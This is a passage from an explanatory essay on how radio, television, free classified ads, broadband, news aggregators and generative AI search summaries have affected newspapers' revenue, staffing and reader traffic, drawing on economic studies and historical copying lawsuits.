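The disagreement matters because higher subscription prices could also explain the loss of readers. If prices did not rise, shrinking news coverage is the more likely cause, and cutting reporters to save money probably drove away some of the readers newspapers had left.

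### Newspapers that survived with less reporting

Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers in a county up to 2010, or on the number of pages in an average issue. Counting newspapers or pages would therefore not have revealed the change. The French evidence on survival is less clear, because two of the twelve national dailies closed in the early 1970s. The study does not attribute those closures to television advertising, and its results hold without the two newspapers.

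Craigslist itself took a fairly small part of newspapers' income. Seamans and Zhu estimate that it saved people who placed classified ads $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. That is about 3% of what newspapers would have earned from classified ads over those eight years if revenue had stayed at its 2000 level of about $19.5 billion a year. Sites such as eBay and Monster also competed for these ads, but their effects are much harder to measure because they opened to the whole country at once.

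Pessimistic forecasts about AI depend on the claim that lost income leads to less reporting, and both cases support it. They also count against the hopeful reply that publishers who lose advertising will invest in journalism to earn more from readers. On average, the publishers in these studies cut journalism, even though their readers had not been offered news anywhere else. The wider internet did offer readers news elsewhere, often free and often taken from the newspapers themselves.

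## What the internet and news aggregators did to newspapers

The internet brought news from thousands of outlets into the home, mostly free, so newspapers could lose readers as well as advertisers. Its effect is hard to isolate because people who like news tend to read it both in print and online. In a study of the *Washington Post* cited in *How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2023), Gentzkow found that the print and online editions looked like complements in simple correlations, but were substitutes once he allowed for how much different people like news. Norway's gradual broadband rollout gave economists a way around this problem.

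### Broadband in Norway

In the late 1990s the Norwegian parliament set out to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Because money was limited and mountains and fjords made some places expensive to connect, broadband reached municipalities in different years. Bhuller and colleagues followed 81 newspapers, with more than 90% of the market, across 420 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They found no link between the timing of broadband's arrival and earlier growth in newspaper sales, though more urban places tended to get it sooner.

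Comparing households that bought broadband with those that didn't would confuse the effect of broadband with the tastes of its buyers. Bhuller and colleagues instead used availability, which households did not choose, to predict use. They then used predicted use to explain sales:

use = δ × availability + controls

sales = λ × predicted use + controls

The controls are like those in the television study, but also account for changes in the age, income and education of each municipality's residents. When broadband availability rose by 10 percentage points, use rose by about 1.4 points the following year, and print circulation later fell by 0.0028 copies per household. Dividing 0.0028 by 0.014 gives the effect of going from no broadband to universal use, a fall of about 0.20 copies per household, or roughly a fifth of the 2000 level of 1.05. Use was well short of universal in 2010, so Bhuller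 and colleagues put the loss by then at about 0.11 copies, almost 40% of the fall from 1.05 to 0.75 over the decade.

Most readers seem to have moved online instead of giving up news. Print readership fell, online readership rose by about as much, and two-thirds of the new online reading was on newspapers' own sites. The change in total readership was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss.

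Norwegian newspapers lost revenue as their readers moved online, because they gave their online articles away until the first paywalls appeared in 2011. Universal broadband use would reduce their revenue from readers and advertisers by 28%. Since only about 62% of households had broadband by 2010, the loss by then was nearer 17%. The newspapers cut costs in about the same proportion, and their profits did not change measurably.

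Cuts were largest among support staff, such as printers, receptionists and delivery workers. With universal use, their hours would fall by 55% and journalists' hours by 38%, although the estimate for journalists is consistent with anything from no loss to twice that. At the actual level of use in 2010, the estimated fall in journalists' hours is about 23%. This is close to the French result, in which national papers lost roughly 21% of their journalists and 18% of their income relative to local ones.

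### More serious news in a smaller paper

Bhuller and colleagues also measured what newspapers wrote about by counting twenty keywords for each of seven subjects, such as "goal" for sport and "voters" for politics. Holding constant which papers people bought, they estimate that universal broadband use would lower the share of sport and entertainment from 35% of these keywords to 29%. The share of politics would rise from 15.6% to 18.5%, and the share of business news would also rise. They attribute this to sport and entertainment being easy to find online, or to publishers adapting to the older readers who still bought print.

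The newspapers also shrank, so a larger share for politics does not necessarily mean more political news. On the same basis, the total printed area of an average copy would fall by 31%. If article text shrank by the same proportion, the amount of political coverage would fall by about 18%. It would grow only if text shrank by less than about 16%, which could happen if much of the lost space had held advertising. Keywords also do not show whether a reporter uncovered a story or rewrote one from a news agency.

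This accounts for some of the contrast with the United States, where studies of television and Craigslist counted stories and mentions of politicians rather than shares. Norway also differs in that broadband had almost no effect on the circulation of its local papers, which was falling for other reasons. Broadband mainly hurt national papers, including the tabloids *VG* and *Dagbladet*, whose circulation would fall by nearly 60% with universal broadband use.

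Norway subsidizes many newspapers directly, which may have kept some small papers going but doesn't explain the overall pattern. Subsidies made up only about 2% of newspapers' revenue on average, though some local papers got as much as a fifth of their income from them. National papers other than the tabloids could receive subsidies, yet they lost as large a share of their circulation as the tabloids, which could not.

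A strong local position fits the evidence better. In Norway, the newspapers with the smallest shares of their local markets in 2000 suffered most of the damage from broadband, whereas a typical local paper sold about one copy for every two households in its main municipality. However, almost every American daily was also the only one in its city by 2000, and many still lost readers and staff to Craigslist. Local dominance therefore does more to explain which Norwegian papers suffered than why the two countries differ.

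Sources of income may matter more. Norwegian newspapers earned about 49% of their market revenue from readers in 2000, while American ones earned about 18%. An American paper could therefore keep most of its readers and still lose much of the revenue that paid for its newsroom. Bhuller and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the Craigslist evidence, where papers that relied on classified ads suffered most.

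They suggest that employment law played a part. Norwegian firms could dismiss workers only if the firm risked a loss or was doing worse than its competitors, so newspapers may have had more staff than they needed until broadband gave them grounds for cuts. This would help explain how newspapers protected their profits, but it is a conjecture.

Bhuller and colleagues do not include ownership among their explanations. An owner who cares about a newspaper's influence or its town might accept lower profits to keep reporters. Their results show little sign of this on average, because the newspapers cut costs by about as much as they lost in revenue, as owners interested only in profit would have wanted.

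### The *New York Times* comes to town

Before most Americans read news online, the *New York Times* was competing with local papers across the country. From 1996 it greatly expanded home delivery outside New York, using satellites to send its pages to distant printing plants. *The New York Times and the Market for Local Newspapers* (George and Waldfogel, 2006) studied about 600 local and regional papers and found that local papers moved towards local news when the *Times* arrived.

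George and Waldfogel could not observe who bought which newspaper, so they compared neighbourhoods. They split 11,612 postcode areas by whether more than 45% of people had a college degree, because graduates were the *Times*'s main audience. Comparing the two groups within the same metropolitan area removes the effect of anything that made the whole area more or less inclined to buy newspapers.

In areas where the *Times* was strongest, local papers sold 16% fewer copies per person in highly educated neighbourhoods, and 7% more in less educated ones, than in similar neighbourhoods where it was weakest. George and Waldfogel estimate that each extra copy of the *Times* displaced about 2.2 local papers in the educated neighbourhoods. A reader who switched accounts for only one of these, so some educated people who did not buy the *Times* probably dropped the local paper because it had changed.

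A directory of journalists' assignments supports this. Between 1993 and 1999, local papers that faced more competition from the *Times* moved reporters and editors from national and foreign news to local news. The share covering local news averaged 18%, and the estimated share is 16 percentage points higher in the areas with the strongest *Times* sales than in those with the weakest. Few places changed nearly that much. In a metropolitan area where *Times* sales grew faster than in three-quarters of the others between 1996 and 2000, the implied rise in the share is only about half a percentage point.

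The local papers may still have lost money, because advertisers pay more for educated and wealthy readers. Their new emphasis on local news also failed to keep many readers from switching to the *Times*, which carried almost no news about those readers' own city.

### When Google stopped linking

An aggregator is a website that collects headlines and short extracts from many news outlets and links to the articles. Publishers have complained since Google News opened in 2002 that people skim it and never visit their sites. Google responds that it sends them visitors. Economists were able to test these claims when links disappeared from Google News during two disputes over payment.

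In December 2009, during contract negotiations, Google stopped adding Associated Press (AP) stories to Google News for about seven weeks, while Yahoo! News kept them. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compared where users of the two services went next. Relative to Yahoo! News, 28% fewer Google News users went on to a news site, a loss of roughly 110 million visits a month. Visits to Google News itself barely changed.

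Google had shown the AP's articles on its own pages, and even readers who could finish a short version there often wanted more. Someone who read an AP story about Michigan's economy might continue to the *Detroit News*, for example. Local sites and national sites with a reputation for quality accounted for most of the lost visits. But Chiou and Tucker counted only visits that followed a visit to an aggregator, so they did not measure how many people skipped a newspaper's home page because they had already looked at Google News.

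Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, calling it unprofitable under a new law that required aggregators to pay publishers for links and extracts. The association of Spanish newspaper publishers had lobbied for the fee. Publishers could not waive it, so none could offer its links free to gain readers from the others.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records from people in Spain who had agreed to share them with Microsoft. They matched 2,317 Google News users with non-users who read similar amounts and kinds of news after Google News closed there. People who read alike without Google News probably have similar tastes, so any difference in their reading before the closure should be the effect of Google News. This assumes that using Google News had no lasting effect on reading habits.

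Before the closure, Google News users viewed about 20% more news pages, including the Google News home page, and about 10% more pages on publishers' own sites, though the gains were uneven.

| Effect of Google News on its users' page views | 20 largest publishers | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | +2%, not significant | +26% |
| Articles | +20% | +45% |
| Home pages | −14% | +5%, not significant |

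Measuring the time people spent on each page gave broadly similar results, so the extra visits were not just quick glances. The records cover only desktop computers and Microsoft's products, which accounted for less than half of news browsing on PCs.

Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, used difference-in-differences to compare Spanish news sites with French ones. They found that the closure of Google News in Spain reduced daily visits by 11%, with the largest losses at sports sites. The published version gives a range of 8% to 14%. The 11% is not directly comparable to the 10% found by Athey and colleagues, because it applies to all visits, while the 10% applies only to people who had used Google News. If most readers never used the service, a 10% loss among those who did would reduce total visits by much less than 11%.

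The two studies also disagree about direct visits to news sites. Athey and colleagues found that former Google News users made more of these after the closure, while Calzada and Gil found a 14% drop across all readers. Calzada and Gil suggest that people discover news sites through aggregators and later visit them directly. Another possibility is that French news reading rose after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, three weeks after the closure. Any such rise that the method did not remove would exaggerate the Spanish loss. Both studies found an overall loss, so the direction of the effect seems well established, but its size does not.

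### What large publishers lost

A service that shows headlines can increase visits to publishers by making articles quicker to find. After losing access to Google News, its users read less breaking news, less hard news and fewer stories on subjects that their favourite outlets covered poorly. They had visited some publishers only because they saw a headline on Google News.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader views a large newspaper's home page three times a day, opens four of its articles and reads one article on a small site. With an aggregator, the reader views the home page twice, opens five of the newspaper's articles and reads two on small sites. Publishers together get nine page views instead of eight, and the large newspaper still gets seven. But if a home page view earns 3 cents in advertising and an article view earns 1 cent, the large newspaper's income from this reader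 falls from 13 cents to 11.

Athey and colleagues note that home pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue. The large publishers that pressed for the Spanish fee may therefore have been right that Google News cost them money, even though it did not reduce their total page views. These publishers also lost some control over which of their stories people saw first, which could weaken their reason to invest in a well-edited home page.

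Few publishers wanted to be left out of aggregators, however. When Google asked German publishers in October 2014 to waive payment or appear with shorter extracts, more than 200 held out at first but soon gave in. Calzada and Gil found no clear loss of visits for the group overall, but sites belonging to Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, lost 7%. Any publisher that leaves an aggregator loses the visits the aggregator creates, and one that leaves alone also loses readers to the rivals that stay.

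### Who gets the readers when rivals copy

Visits to small sites help original reporting only if those sites do their own reporting. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that if small outlets mostly copy larger ones, sending them readers could reduce what the original reporters earn. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, measured copying directly. They collected 2.5 million documents that French newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and other news outlets published online in 2013. They used software to group the documents into 25,000 stories and search them for passages identical to something already published.

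Other outlets took 169 minutes on average to pick up a story, but less than four minutes in a quarter of cases. Only about a third of the text was original. Much of the rest came from news agencies whose customers had paid to use it, but on average 16% of a document's text matched a competitor's. The software could not detect paraphrase, so the true amount of copying is higher. Excluding agency copy, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied.

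Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text received between 45% and 61% of the audience, compared with the third or so it would have received if readers had spread themselves evenly over everything published. They found that raising the original share of an article by 50 percentage points increased its Facebook shares by about 40%, controlling for the event, the date and the outlet. Copies reproduced on average only 9.4% of the article they took from, which gave some readers a reason to seek out the original. Readers may not do so if an AI answer satisfies them.

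These audience figures are indirect because Cagé and colleagues had daily visitor numbers for each site but not for each article. They estimated article readership from social media shares, partly using 2017 data from *Le Monde*. People may share articles they have not read, and an original article may earn more or less per reader than a copy. Original text also includes new material that an outlet adds to someone else's story, so not all of the 45% to 61% goes to whoever broke the news. In the published version, Cagé and colleagues warn that copying may severely threaten news outlets' commercial viability, although the preference for originals reduces the danger.

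The housing authority investigation costs 20,000. Suppose that 200,000 people read about its findings on one site or another, and that each reader is worth 0.20 to the site they visit. The newspaper that did the work breaks even if it attracts half of them, which is within the range that Cagé and colleagues estimated. It loses money if it attracts a third of them, which earns it about 13,000, or 45%, which earns it 18,000. At 61% it earns about 24,000 and makes a profit.

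## Where the comparison with earlier media holds and where it fails

Radio, television, Craigslist, broadband and news aggregators each affected newspapers in a different way, and generative AI has something in common with all of them.

| New medium | Took readers | Took advertising | Used newspapers' reporting | Cut newspapers' costs | Sent readers back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | No lasting fall in sales | Probably, mostly national | At first, partly by copying | No | Bulletins urged it, effect unknown |
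| Television | Yes, from evening papers | Yes, national | Not measured | No | No |
| Free classified ads | Only as papers shrank | Yes, classified | No | No | No |
| Broadband | Yes, from print | Yes | Partly, through sites that copied | Yes, printing and delivery | Yes, to papers' free websites |
| Aggregators | Yes, from large papers' home pages | Probably some, from large papers | Yes | No | Yes, especially to small sites |
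| Generative AI | Expected, amount disputed | Possible | Yes | Yes, for routine work | Some, through links |

According to yearly totals in Jackaway's history, daily newspaper sales fell by 11% between 1929 and 1933, but by 1937 they were 5% above their 1929 level, even though radio had kept growing. Newspaper advertising recovered less, bringing in about $600 million in 1937, a quarter less than in 1929, while radio's advertising revenue had more than tripled to $145 million. The Depression probably explains most of the fall in newspaper sales, though sales might have grown faster without radio.

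People who think AI differs from all these rivals usually point out that it uses news as raw material, can write articles, and lowers publishers' costs.

### Copied news in court

News companies copied one another for profit long before AI. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a dispute between two American news agencies. The AP spent about $3.5 million a year gathering news for some 950 newspapers, and the International News Service (INS) spent more than $2 million for about 400. INS also took stories from AP members' public bulletin boards and early editions in eastern cities and telegraphed them west, sometimes without rewriting them. Because of the time difference, its western customers could print an AP story as early as the AP's own papers there, or occasionally earlier.

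The majority accepted that nobody owns the facts of the news, "the history of the day", and that anyone who bought a paper could repeat them. But it held that the AP had a limited "quasi-property" right against a rival in the same business while the news was fresh. INS could still use an AP story as a tip if it checked the facts itself. The majority reasoned that if competitors could sell copies immediately, gathering news might pay so little that the service would stop. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use a model to make a similar argument about AI.

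A temporary right of this kind can be worth a great deal. Suppose the housing authority investigation attracts readers at an even rate over twelve hours and earns 2,000 an hour, or 24,000 in all. If a rival copies it immediately and takes half the readers, the newspaper earns 12,000, less than the 20,000 the work cost. If the rival has to wait eight hours, the newspaper earns 16,000 before the copy appears and 4,000 afterwards, so it breaks even. But a short delay would not affect a chatbot that answers questions about the housing authority months later.

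Three of the eight participating justices disagreed with the majority's reasoning. Justice Holmes, joined by Justice McKenna, thought INS's only wrong was implying that it had gathered the news itself, and he would have let INS publish straight away if it credited the AP. A similar rule for AI answers would tell readers who did the reporting, but it would bring the newspaper no income unless readers followed the link.

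Justice Brandeis thought the copying was obviously unjust but wanted legislators to deal with it, because a new property right in news could harm the public. Foreign governments had cut INS off from war news, so an injunction might leave the readers of 400 newspapers without that news. He suggested that a legislature might protect news only if the agency that gathered it agreed to supply every newspaper at reasonable rates.

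Later events gave Brandeis's worry some support. According to *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era*, the AP's bylaws barred members from selling news to outsiders and let each member block a local rival from joining unless four-fifths of the members voted to admit it. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in 1945. Baird (2005), in *Property, Natural Monopoly, and the Uneasy Legacy of INS v. AP*, adds that the AP and INS were not ordinary rivals, since the AP's most important member also owned INS. Baird thinks this helps explain why the ruling in *INS v. AP* set out a principle with no clear limits.

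### The radio station that read out the papers

In the 1930s judges had to decide whether the 1918 ruling also covered radio. KVOS, a station in Bellingham, Washington, broadcast a "Newspaper of the Air" three times a day. The AP sued in 1934, complaining that the station took stories from three AP member papers and broadcast them before some subscribers had received their copies. The AP had already won a similar case in South Dakota, and four New Orleans newspapers had won another.

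In *Associated Press v. KVOS, Inc*, the trial judge, Bowen (1934), found that the radio station KVOS had copied news but ruled in its favour. He reasoned that newspapers and the station did not compete in selling news, because newspapers sold it and the station gave it away, even though both sold advertising. He held that the public could use a story once a paper had published it, and that only Congress could change that. He compared the dispute to motor buses displacing electric street railways.

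Denman (1935), in *Associated Press v. KVOS, Inc*, overturned that decision on appeal. The AP had documented 180 broadcasts, and in 153 of them he found too much copying to be a coincidence, with 425 identical paragraphs. KVOS also charged advertisers more during its news programmes, so Denman saw the station as using free news to compete for the newspapers' advertisers. He held that the public had an interest in protecting the income that paid for gathering news, and he ordered an injunction.

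The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in 1936 without deciding whether the copying was lawful. Federal courts could hear the case only if more than $3,000 was at stake, and the AP had not proved that it was. The AP pointed to the $8,000 or more that local newspapers paid it each month. But the AP made no profit and only divided its costs, so the Court reasoned that it would not lose this money if the papers stopped paying. The AP had offered no evidence of the papers' own losses. A publisher today faces a similar difficulty if it has to show how many readers it lost to an AI answer.

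The law remained unsettled. In *Twentieth Century Sporting Club, Inc., and Others*, a later court cited Denman's view that newspapers and broadcasters compete, but noted that his ruling had been reversed. In the 1950s, newspaper publishers in Sitka, Alaska, sued a station for broadcasting their AP news, and Judge Folta remarked that the question appeared to be new. *Collaboration and Competition* doubts that INS would lose under most American states' laws today. Publishers are now in court over copying again, against AI companies.

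Radio came to rely less on copying newspapers mainly because it could buy news instead. The Nation's *Radio Invades Journalism* (1935) describes how early radio news required only a good talker and a copy of the afternoon paper. Within fourteen months of its launch, the news agency Transradio and its affiliate were supplying more than 200 stations. Its customers included 27 publishers who owned stations and had publicly supported restrictions on radio news. Transradio's founder maintained that its own correspondents gathered or confirmed every story, so some of radio's money went into reporting. Other stations, however, went on copying their local papers.

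AI companies could likewise buy national and foreign news from a few agencies. Local news is a harder case because often only one newspaper covers a town's council. If that newspaper closes, an AI company has no other supplier to pay.

### Software that writes the article

INS needed people to rewrite AP stories, and KVOS needed someone to read them aloud. Google News mostly showed extracts. Generative AI is the first technology that lets a distributor produce a whole article without a human writer, combining several sources and fitting the text to one reader's question.

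Evidence on news aggregators is a doubtful guide to the effects of chatbots, because readers of short AP stories on Google News often went on to other sites for more detail, which a chatbot can supply itself. The benefit to publishers may therefore be weaker with AI answers, while the harm remains.

Copying is also harder to prove when software paraphrases, because an AI answer can repeat every fact in an investigation without using any of its sentences. Denman relied on identical paragraphs and set aside 27 broadcasts because reporters covering the same event might have written similar sentences.

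The history also offers little guidance on how far software might replace journalists. Craigslist and French television commercials took income from newspapers but could not do a reporter's job. A publisher who loses income can now use AI to replace some staff. Newsrooms might then shrink more for a given loss of income than in the past, unless publishers use the savings to keep reporters.

### The telegraph and the news agencies

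Lower costs have helped newspapers before. The telegraph let news agencies spread the cost of reporting across many papers. The AP's $3.5 million annual budget averaged about $3,700 per member, and no member could have covered the world alone for that amount. The trial court in *Associated Press v. International News Service* thought that no modern daily could do without a good news agency.

The example of news agencies supports the hope that AI will help newspapers, but agencies saved money by sharing the cost of finding facts. The AI tools that most resemble them search documents or public records rather than write text.

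Competition may also limit what newspapers gain from generative AI. AP members could block local rivals from joining, so they kept much of the advantage of cheap national news. But anyone can buy access to a language model, including the owner of an AI content farm. When every competitor's costs fall, much of the saving may go to readers and advertisers through lower prices.

When television arrived, agency copy made it easier to cut local reporting. Cheap AI text could do the same by giving editors another way to fill space when money is short.

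Whether savings from AI lead to more reporting depends on where they occur. In the earlier French example, a reporter who cost 50,000 a year brought in only 48,000 after advertising fell. If AI saves the newspaper 100,000 on page design, its profit rises, but hiring this reporter would still lose it 2,000. If AI research tools let the reporter attract 315 readers instead of 300, the reporter brings in 50,400 and is worth hiring. General savings can still protect reporting at a newspaper at risk of closing, because they may keep it open.

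### Limits of the historical evidence

There are few cases, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States and Norway, with some from France and Spain. The periods studied are also short; the Norwegian data, for example, cover one decade. If people never get into the habit of buying a newspaper, the effect on readership may take longer than that to appear.

Most of the shocks were also small. Even broadband, one of the larger ones, had cost Norwegian newspapers only about 17% of their revenue by 2010. Publishing executives expect visits from search to fall by 43%. If income fell by anywhere near as much, the loss would be outside the range of most of the historical evidence.

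Newspapers are also weaker now, without the high profits that helped them absorb earlier losses. A newsroom of 100 can lose a fifth of its staff and still cover the courts, but one with three news reporters, like the *Southern Illinoisan*'s, may have to stop covering a whole subject if one reporter leaves.

The reassuring examples also come mostly from media that lasted. In 1995, Jackaway found that forecasts of the death of newspapers, cinema and network television had been consistently wrong, and thought newspapers would probably survive online services too. Many did, but with far fewer employees. By Jackaway's own account, though, the telegraph had almost disappeared. Averages across newspapers have the same problem, because papers that close usually drop out of later staff and circulation figures, which can make the industry look healthier than it was.

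### What the older cases predict

If AI reduces newspapers' income and nobody replaces the money, the older cases suggest that newsrooms will shrink, probably before many newspapers close. The French and Norwegian newsrooms shrank by roughly 1.2 and 1.35 times the percentage fall in income, though the Norwegian figure is uncertain. If the invented newspaper, which earns 8 million from advertisers and 3 million from readers, lost 12% of its advertising income to AI, its total income would fall by just under 9%. At those ratios, its newsroom would be 10% to 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been. In the United States, local and political reporting would be most at risk.

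The prediction changes if AI answers send publishers more visits than they take away, as Google News did. Publishers as a group would then lose little or even gain, although large ones could still lose income from their home pages. The prediction also changes if AI tools increase the revenue a reporter brings in by more than AI answers reduce it. The telegraph and the news agencies are the best precedent for that outcome, but they sold their service to newspapers and did not answer readers' questions.

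## Do AI answers keep readers away from news sites?

Visits to American news sites have fallen steeply since 2024, the year Google made AI Overviews available to all its American users. The timing alone is only weak evidence that AI caused the drop, because an election had drawn unusually many readers that year and people were also moving to video apps. Estimating AI's share of the loss requires evidence of how getting an AI answer changes what people do.

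### An experiment that hid the summaries

Early studies compared searches that produced an AI Overview with searches that did not. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% when it didn't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cautions that this comparison cannot show that the summaries caused the difference. Someone who asks how tall a mountain is may not want to open a website even without a summary.

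Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, got around this problem by removing the summaries for some people and not for others. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual and 374 to see it with any AI Overview deleted and the other results moved up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

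Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no summary, which is consistent with the summary causing the gap. The June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) estimates that an AI Overview reduces clicks to websites by 39.8% and increases zero-click searches by 34.5%.

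The effect on all clicks from search is smaller, because most searches produce no AI Overview. A 38% loss on 42% of searches is about 16% of all search clicks. This assumes that those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks as the rest, which is nearly true. With the summary hidden, they led to 0.61 clicks each, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for other searches. The June figures also give 16%.

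AI Overviews cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than four-fifths of them did, but had no effect lower down. Google decides where each one goes, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference. The links inside the summaries did little to make up for the loss. They supplied about 8% of all clicks, Agarwal and Sen write in an article for ProMarket.

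After two weeks, people who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with Google as people who kept them, and found information just as easily. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take visits from publishers without measurably improving search. This may undervalue the summaries, because people rated their experience on five-point scales at the end and could easily have overlooked a few seconds saved on each search.

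The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. According to the trade site PPC Land, they made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. But many of them removed or bypassed the extension, so the 0.36 figure describes people who were willing to keep using AI Mode. Even they rated it more than a point lower for overall satisfaction.

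The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the effect could be larger on phones, where a summary can fill most of the screen. The volunteers were active Chrome users, and there were fewer of them than the roughly 1,500 planned in the study's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). For publishers, the main limitation is that the experiment counted all searches equally, whether or not they were about news.

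### The loss at Wikipedia

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. It compares monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to their German and French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. After May, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The paper estimates the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

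These figures are far below 39.8% because they cover every search visit to English Wikipedia, including visits from people who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits would have dropped by 12% to 14%, which is close to the 16% that the experiment implies. The true drop among Americans is probably smaller, because Google extended AI Overviews to other English-speaking readers before the end of 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that people who volunteer for a browsing experiment may be unusually active and knowledgeable searchers.

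Wikipedia is an imperfect stand-in for a newspaper. Its short factual articles are easy to summarise, which should make it more vulnerable to losing readers, but it is also one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often. Reddit, which they also cite heavily, gained comments and commenters after AI Overviews arrived, according to another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan discuss. A site's losses may therefore depend on how prominently AI Overviews feature it.

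### What happens after people adopt a chatbot

AI Overviews can only affect searches that people still make, and someone who takes up a chatbot may stop searching. Nicolas Padilla of London Business School and three colleagues looked for this effect in the 2022 and 2023 desktop browsing records of more than a million Americans. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, they compared 2,041 people who had begun to use a chatbot every week with people who took it up later.

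The new users searched as much as before for about five months, after which their searches fell by 21.7% of their earlier average. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, but people kept typing the names of websites they wanted to visit. Traffic to the 500 largest sites did not fall measurably, while traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%. There are about 4.5 million of these small sites, and together they receive a quarter of all traffic. A newspaper whose readers search for it by name is therefore at less risk of losing them than one whose readers find it by asking a question.

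Those early chatbots made many mistakes, and ChatGPT could not look up current web pages through its Search feature until October 2024. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied American households' desktop browsing from then until July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This gap overstates how much the two differ as sources of information, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. But among people who did go to an outside website, a smaller share went to sites that rely on advertising from ChatGPT than from Google.

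Shi and colleagues found that households that took up ChatGPT at first searched slightly more, but after 20 to 30 weeks searched about 39% less than before. But households chose when to start, and whatever prompted them, such as a new job, might also have changed how much they searched. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison using a date that households did not choose, 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Compared with households that had been using Google's chatbot, those that gained access used ChatGPT more, but there was no detectable overall drop in their searches. Only households that had searched relatively little before cut back, by about 36%. Chatbots probably do replace some searches, but the evidence is too uncertain to attribute the whole 39% drop to ChatGPT.

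### Asking chatbots for news

Few people depend on chatbots for news yet. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, a tenth of respondents used them for news each week. Of these, 35% (between 3% and 4% of all respondents) asked for the latest news, the use most likely to replace a visit to a news site.

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original story. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mainly because only 9% of people in those countries used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that almost half of those users often click through, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that outside visits accompanied only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. People may exaggerate in surveys, and those who ask a chatbot about the news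 tend to be very interested in news anyway.

Of the chatbot users who click through to a news site, 51% do so for more detail, compared with about 60% of people who come from search or social media. Chatbot users are more likely to want to check the news or learn about its source. Their visits depend partly on doubt about chatbots' answers, so publishers could lose some of them as people come to trust chatbots more. People who don't use chatbots trust them far less than users do, and only 17% of non-users trust news from a chatbot.

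### How far visits to news sites have fallen

The Axios article *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) contains a widely repeated measure of the decline. It charts estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that American traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026.

Those numbers cannot be monthly totals, because the *New York Times* alone had 406 million visits in July 2026, according to *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026), an analysis for the trade publication Press Gazette. They may be monthly averages per site. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the number of sites at roughly 100. The fifty largest news sites averaged about 62 million visits each in July, and a longer list should have a lower average. This explanation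 fits only roughly, though, because the next fifty sites would need about 33 million visits each to bring the average to 47.6 million. The percentage fall doesn't depend on the unit, as long as Similarweb measured both months the same way.

The starting month matters more, because Americans elected a president in November 2024 and many news sites had far more visitors than usual. By December, visits to CNN had fallen by 22.5% and visits to Fox News by 17%, Press Gazette reported. Some of the 30% drop therefore happened within weeks, for reasons unrelated to AI.

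Comparing the same month in different years avoids some of this problem. Tobitt found that the fifty largest news sites of 2026 had 4.0 billion visits in July 2023, 4.9 billion in July 2024 and 3.1 billion in July 2026. Visits fell 37% over the last two years, but July 2024 was not an ordinary month either, since a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Since July 2023, visits have fallen by a little over a fifth. The real decline may be larger, because Tobitt's list leaves out sites that had shrunk too much to be among the top fifty in 2026.

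### How much of the fall AI explains

The fifty largest American news sites got an average of 32% of their visits from search in July 2024. If AI Overviews removed 16% of their search clicks, the sites would lose about 5% of all their visits, but they actually lost 37%.

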